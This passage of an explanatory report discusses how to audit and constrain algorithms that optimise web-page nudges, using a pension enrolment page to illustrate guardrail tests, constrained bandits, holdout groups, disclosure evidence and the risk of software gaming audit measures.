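A test with very few users will rarely show a clear decline, so a harmful change can pass the third condition. The same test will usually fail the second condition, because it cannot rule out a large decline. An auditor worried about missed payments should therefore make them a guardrail, so that the operator has to show the page is safe.

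But guardrails can cause many false alarms. If a harmless page has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. Schultzberg and his co-authors correct this by making each test more sensitive. To keep the overall chance of rejecting a good page at 20%, the operator divides that 20% among the ten guardrails and the success test. Each test may then reject a good page only 1.8% of the time. Because this requires a little over twice as many visitors, a few well-chosen guardrails are often better than a long list.

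Missed harms are a particular problem when they affect a minority. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated an experiment with 2,000 people in which a treatment harmed 10% of them and had no effect on the rest. A standard test on the average result halfway through stopped the experiment less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was large.

Adam and colleagues' remedy, called CLASH, uses people's characteristics to estimate how likely the treatment is to harm each of them, then repeats the stopping test with more weight on those most likely to be harmed. In simulations it stopped harmful experiments more often than the standard test, without stopping harmless ones more often. They also applied it to data from a company's 500,000-user test of a software update that had made the experience much worse in one of eight regions. CLASH would have stopped the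 test after 40,000 users, compared with 60,000 for the standard method. It works less well with very small samples or hundreds of characteristics, and it cannot find a harmed group if nothing in the data is related to who belongs to it.

Adam and colleagues leave people to decide whether to end the test for everybody, end it only for the harmed group, or let it continue. They also warn that stopping the test to protect one group can deprive another of a benefit.

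A missed harm often lasts longer than a false alarm. If an operator drops a good page, its score falls and staff have a reason to test the page again, but they may have no reason to check a harmful page that stays in use with a high score.

### Restricting features, variants and personalisation

The simplest restriction is to shorten the list of features that the software may alter. The pension agency could require the fee notice to stay above the button, which would prevent a repeat of the same harm. But the software might then raise enrolment by showing the notice in pale grey or beside a bright picture. The agency should therefore specify what the notice has to achieve, as well as its position, size and contrast. It could also begin with few permitted changes and add more as evidence accumulates. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*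 (2022) describes a similar method for bandits, which gradually widens an initial set of actions to limit unexpected behaviour. Starting with few changes makes improvements slower to find, and features that are harmless alone may still be harmful together.

Human approval of new variants can catch such combinations, because the reviewer sees the whole page. Reading the charity's 360 donation pages at two minutes each would take 12 hours, which is feasible once but not every day. The agency could require approval only before a variant reaches about 1% of visitors. Reviewers should compare each variant with the original page rather than the previous one, or they may approve a long series of small exaggerations. Approval fails when reviewers rush or when a harmful change looks like a simple layout change, as moving the fee notice might.

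Limits on personalisation are meant to keep the software from singling out people who are easy to steer. An operator can forbid it from using signs of debt or illness, or require it to show everyone the same page. Forbidding particular data often fails because other data, such as the website a visitor came from, are correlated with them. A single page is more reliable, but it is not necessarily safe. It also loses the benefits of good targeting, which on the pension page are worth at most £3.20 per visitor.

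### Adding the omitted outcome to the target

An operator can discourage harm without restricting the software, for example by deducting points for it. If the pension agency could learn, with workers' permission, which enrollees had costly debts, it could keep awarding one point for each enrolment but deduct a penalty for each indebted worker who enrols. With a penalty of less than one point, the software would still gain points by enrolling indebted workers.

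| Version of the page | Score per 1,000 visitors, no penalty | Penalty of half a point | Penalty of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old page | 400 | 350 | 300 |
| Amount pre-selected only | 444 | 390 | 336 |
| Notice moved only | 472 | 380 | 288 |
| Both changes | 520 | 416 | 312 |

With a penalty of half a point, the software still chooses the page with both changes. It chooses a different page only when the penalty exceeds 0.76 points. An agency that picked half a point because it sounded reasonable could claim to have included debt in the target without changing anything for workers.

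The agency could set the penalty from its welfare estimates, but those may be wrong, and debts take time to appear. It might base the penalty on early withdrawals instead, provided the software had no control over the withdrawal form.

### Hard limits and constrained bandits

A hard limit on harm prevents the software from exceeding that limit, however many enrolments it would gain. One way to apply such a limit is a constrained bandit, a bandit algorithm that raises one measure while keeping another above a floor. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (Daulton, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes one developed at Facebook for video uploads. Higher-quality videos make bigger files, which fail to upload more often, so the company wanted to raise quality without making uploads less reliable.

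On the pension page, the second measure could be the share of visitors who correctly answer a question about the fees just after deciding. The agency allows this share to fall by at most 5% of its level on the old page. The software then repeats these steps for each visitor:

1. It looks at the visitor's features and notes what the old page would score.
2. From the results so far, it draws one plausible set of estimates for every page, covering both enrolment and knowledge of the fees.
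3. It rules out each page whose estimate for knowledge is less than 95% of the old page's estimate.
4. It shows the remaining page with the highest estimated enrolment.
5. It records whether the visitor enrolled and answered correctly, and updates its estimates.

In one invented draw, the old page scores 60% for knowledge, which makes the floor 57%. A page with 52% enrolment and 35% knowledge is ruled out, and the software shows one with 45% enrolment and 59% knowledge. In symbols, a page *a* is acceptable for a visitor with features *x* if

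E[*c* | *x*, *a*] ≥ (1 − *α*) E[*c* | *x*, *b*]

where *c* is the protected measure, *b* is the old page, *α* is the largest acceptable fall and E means the expected value.

Daulton and colleagues apply the limit to each case because a limit on the running total can be met even when some users are harmed. They compared the two approaches in 1,000 simulated problems with 100 options each. With looser limits, the algorithm that had to satisfy only a cumulative limit broke the limit for individual cases more than 40% of the time, because good results in other cases offset the bad ones. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) makes the same point about clinical trials, where alternating between an ineffective placebo and a harmful dose does not help patients.

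Enforcing the limit in each case is also difficult. In the simulations, one cautious algorithm never broke the limit but hardly departed from the old policy. Daulton's algorithm did much better on the main measure but sometimes broke the limit, especially early on, because its random draws can make a bad option look acceptable. The options should therefore never include a page that breaches a fixed constraint.

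An expected value can also obscure rare but large losses. A page that costs 99 people nothing and one person £2,000 has an average cost of £20. *Safety by Design* (2026) sets a stricter limit, requiring the actual cost to stay below a threshold with high probability. The paper also covers the first round, when the software has no data to estimate the risk from.

These guarantees cover only the harm that the operator measures. If missed loan payments take six months to appear and 100,000 people use the page each year, about 50,000 will have seen it before the software receives the first results. Daulton and colleagues also acknowledge that, because their limit is based on a comparison with the old policy, it will let any unfair treatment under that policy continue.

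### A lasting holdout group

A holdout group is a random set of people who keep seeing the old design or a neutral one, so that the operator can compare long-run effects. It helps the operator detect harms that appear after the software has chosen a winning design, and measure the combined effect of many small changes. The operator needs to recognise returning visitors and show them the same version each time.

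If the pension agency keeps 5% of its 100,000 yearly visitors on the old page, that group will include about 2,000 indebted workers. Because many more people see the other version, the agency would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in missed payments among indebted visitors from 8% to 10%. Keeping only 1% on the old page would leave about 400 indebted workers in the group, too few to detect that rise reliably. The agency would still need permission to check the workers' loan records.

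If the new page is better, people in the holdout lose money. Keeping 5,000 people on the old page instead of the one with only a pre-selected amount would cost them about £38,000 a year in total. Managers may also want to end the holdout to raise enrolment, so the agency should fix its size and duration in advance. But the agency must not keep showing a page it knows is harmful just to complete the comparison.

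### Disclosure and its effect on nudges

An operator can also tell people about a nudge and let them refuse it. Most of the evidence suggests that disclosure doesn't stop nudges from working, although many people expect it to.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of whether disclosing a nudge changes its effect. It combined 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Each study compared the same kind of nudge with and without an explanatory message. In the 55 results on behaviour, the transparent nudges were slightly more effective, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure made no clear difference to people's intentions or their opinions of the nudge.

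The small advantage is uncertain. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and two methods of correcting for this gave estimates that could not be distinguished from zero, while a third gave a larger effect of 0.40. Among the studies that also had a group with no nudge, transparent and opaque nudges were equally effective. *Fear of the Light*, an earlier version by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues that covered 19 studies, also found no difference. These results suggest that disclosure usually does little to weaken the nudges researchers have tested.

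Defaults account for 103 of the 117 results. All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, and most involved small stakes or hypothetical choices. The evidence therefore applies better to the pre-selected contribution than to the position of the fee notice, and no study has tested either with as much at stake as in a real pension.

What the operator discloses may matter too. In an article for the University of Pennsylvania, Hendrik Bruns describes an earlier review of 87 tests. Transparency helped in 38% of them and had no effect in 60%. Only explaining how the nudge works seemed to make it more effective, but operators of machine-learned nudges often cannot explain this.

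If disclosure does not weaken a default, it gives people little protection from a bad one, though it is still a fair way to use a good one. A worker who reads "we have selected an amount for you" may keep an unsuitable amount anyway. But if a nudge works by hiding a fact, telling people the fact removes the cause. The pension agency would therefore achieve much more by showing workers the fees than by announcing that software had moved the fee notice.

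### The remedy for the pension page

The agency should restore the notice above the button at once and keep the pre-selected amount for now. The auditor estimates that the page with both features has the highest average gain of the four, £57.60 per visitor, and an enrolment rate of 44.4%. That rate is 7.6 percentage points below the 52% the software achieved, so the agency would lose 76 enrolments per 1,000 visitors. Managers who have reported the 52% will have to explain the fall, which is easier if they also publish the welfare figures.

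Pre-selection still leaves some indebted workers worse off. It enrols 36 more under-savers per 1,000 visitors than the old page did, but also eight more indebted workers. Kasy argues that trading one person's gains against another's losses calls for public debate and democratic decisions. For a public agency, that means publishing both numbers and letting the elected body that oversees it accept or reject the trade-off. The agency can also try to reduce the number of indebted workers who stay enrolled, for example by repeating the advice about loans after enrolment and offering immediate cancellation.

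The decision to keep the suggested amount is provisional. The agency still has to publish a defence of that amount, and the auditor still has to check the contributions of people who would have enrolled anyway. If the defence or the check fails, the agency should go back to leaving the field empty.

Correcting the page does not help people who have already used it. The agency should write to everyone who enrolled while the notice was below the button, because it cannot tell which of them would not have enrolled if they had seen the old page. It should set out the fees and the advice about loans, and let them all leave without a penalty.

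### When the audit measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law also applies to audit measures once staff try to improve them or software is optimized to do so. Suppose the agency requires that the fee notice appear on the screens of 90% of enrollees. The software could meet this requirement with a page that scrolls quickly past the notice on its way to the button, which would raise the measure without teaching workers anything more about the fees.

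This can happen even when a check is quite accurate. Suppose the software can build 1,000 pages, 100 of them harmful, and a check catches 90% of the harmful ones. Ten harmful pages pass, along with the 900 harmless ones. If hiding a drawback raises enrolment more than anything else, one of those ten will have the highest score and the software will choose it. The more pages the software can try, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that the check misses.

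One defence is to withhold some measures from the software. Machine learning has a related practice, which Kasy calls data splitting. Developers run an algorithm on one part of the data and estimate its errors on another, because it may do well on the first part only by fitting chance patterns in it. But they then adjust the algorithm to reduce those estimated errors, so the second part also influences the result. In an audit, a hidden measure can likewise become part of the target if managers delete every page that does badly on it and try again until one passes. The auditor should therefore keep at least one measure, such as the results of sessions with an adviser, hidden from both the software and its managers between audits.

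Rotating the checks makes it harder to prepare for any one of them. The auditor might test knowledge of the fees in spring, loan payments in summer and the withdrawal form in autumn. Results from different checks are hard to compare over time, so one core measure should stay the same.

A good audit result also stops being reliable when conditions change. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) warns that its method can behave unexpectedly if the environment changes, and advises monitoring many short-term and long-term measures. The operator should commission a new audit when the software gets new kinds of variants, different people start using the page, or anyone changes the target. On the pension page, pre-selection helps on average because 60% of visitors are under-savers. If an advertising campaign raised the share of indebted visitors from 40% to more than about 69%, and each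 group behaved as before, the same pre-selected amount would do more harm than good.

### The cost of caution

All these controls can deprive people of nudges that would have helped them. If the pension agency reacted to the audit by banning every pre-selected amount, its visitors would lose £7.60 each on average, or £760,000 a year for 100,000 people. Most of the under-savers who missed out would never know it, so they would be no more likely to complain than people who missed the fee notice. Nallur and colleagues ask whether failing to intervene might count as a harm when the benefit is large enough.

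This is a good argument against blanket bans and long lists of guardrails, but a weaker one against controls in general. The agency can try a promising page again next month with better evidence, but it may not be able to repair a worker's credit record. Some controls also help the agency find good nudges. If it hadn't tested the two changes separately, it might have discarded the pre-selected amount along with the notice's new position.

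Controls should be proportionate to what people stand to lose. A library testing two renewal reminders needs little more than accurate wording and a way for patrons to complain. An agency that lets software redesign a pension form should pay for a holdout group and outside audits. If it can't afford them, it can still run ordinary A/B tests on a few pages its staff have read.
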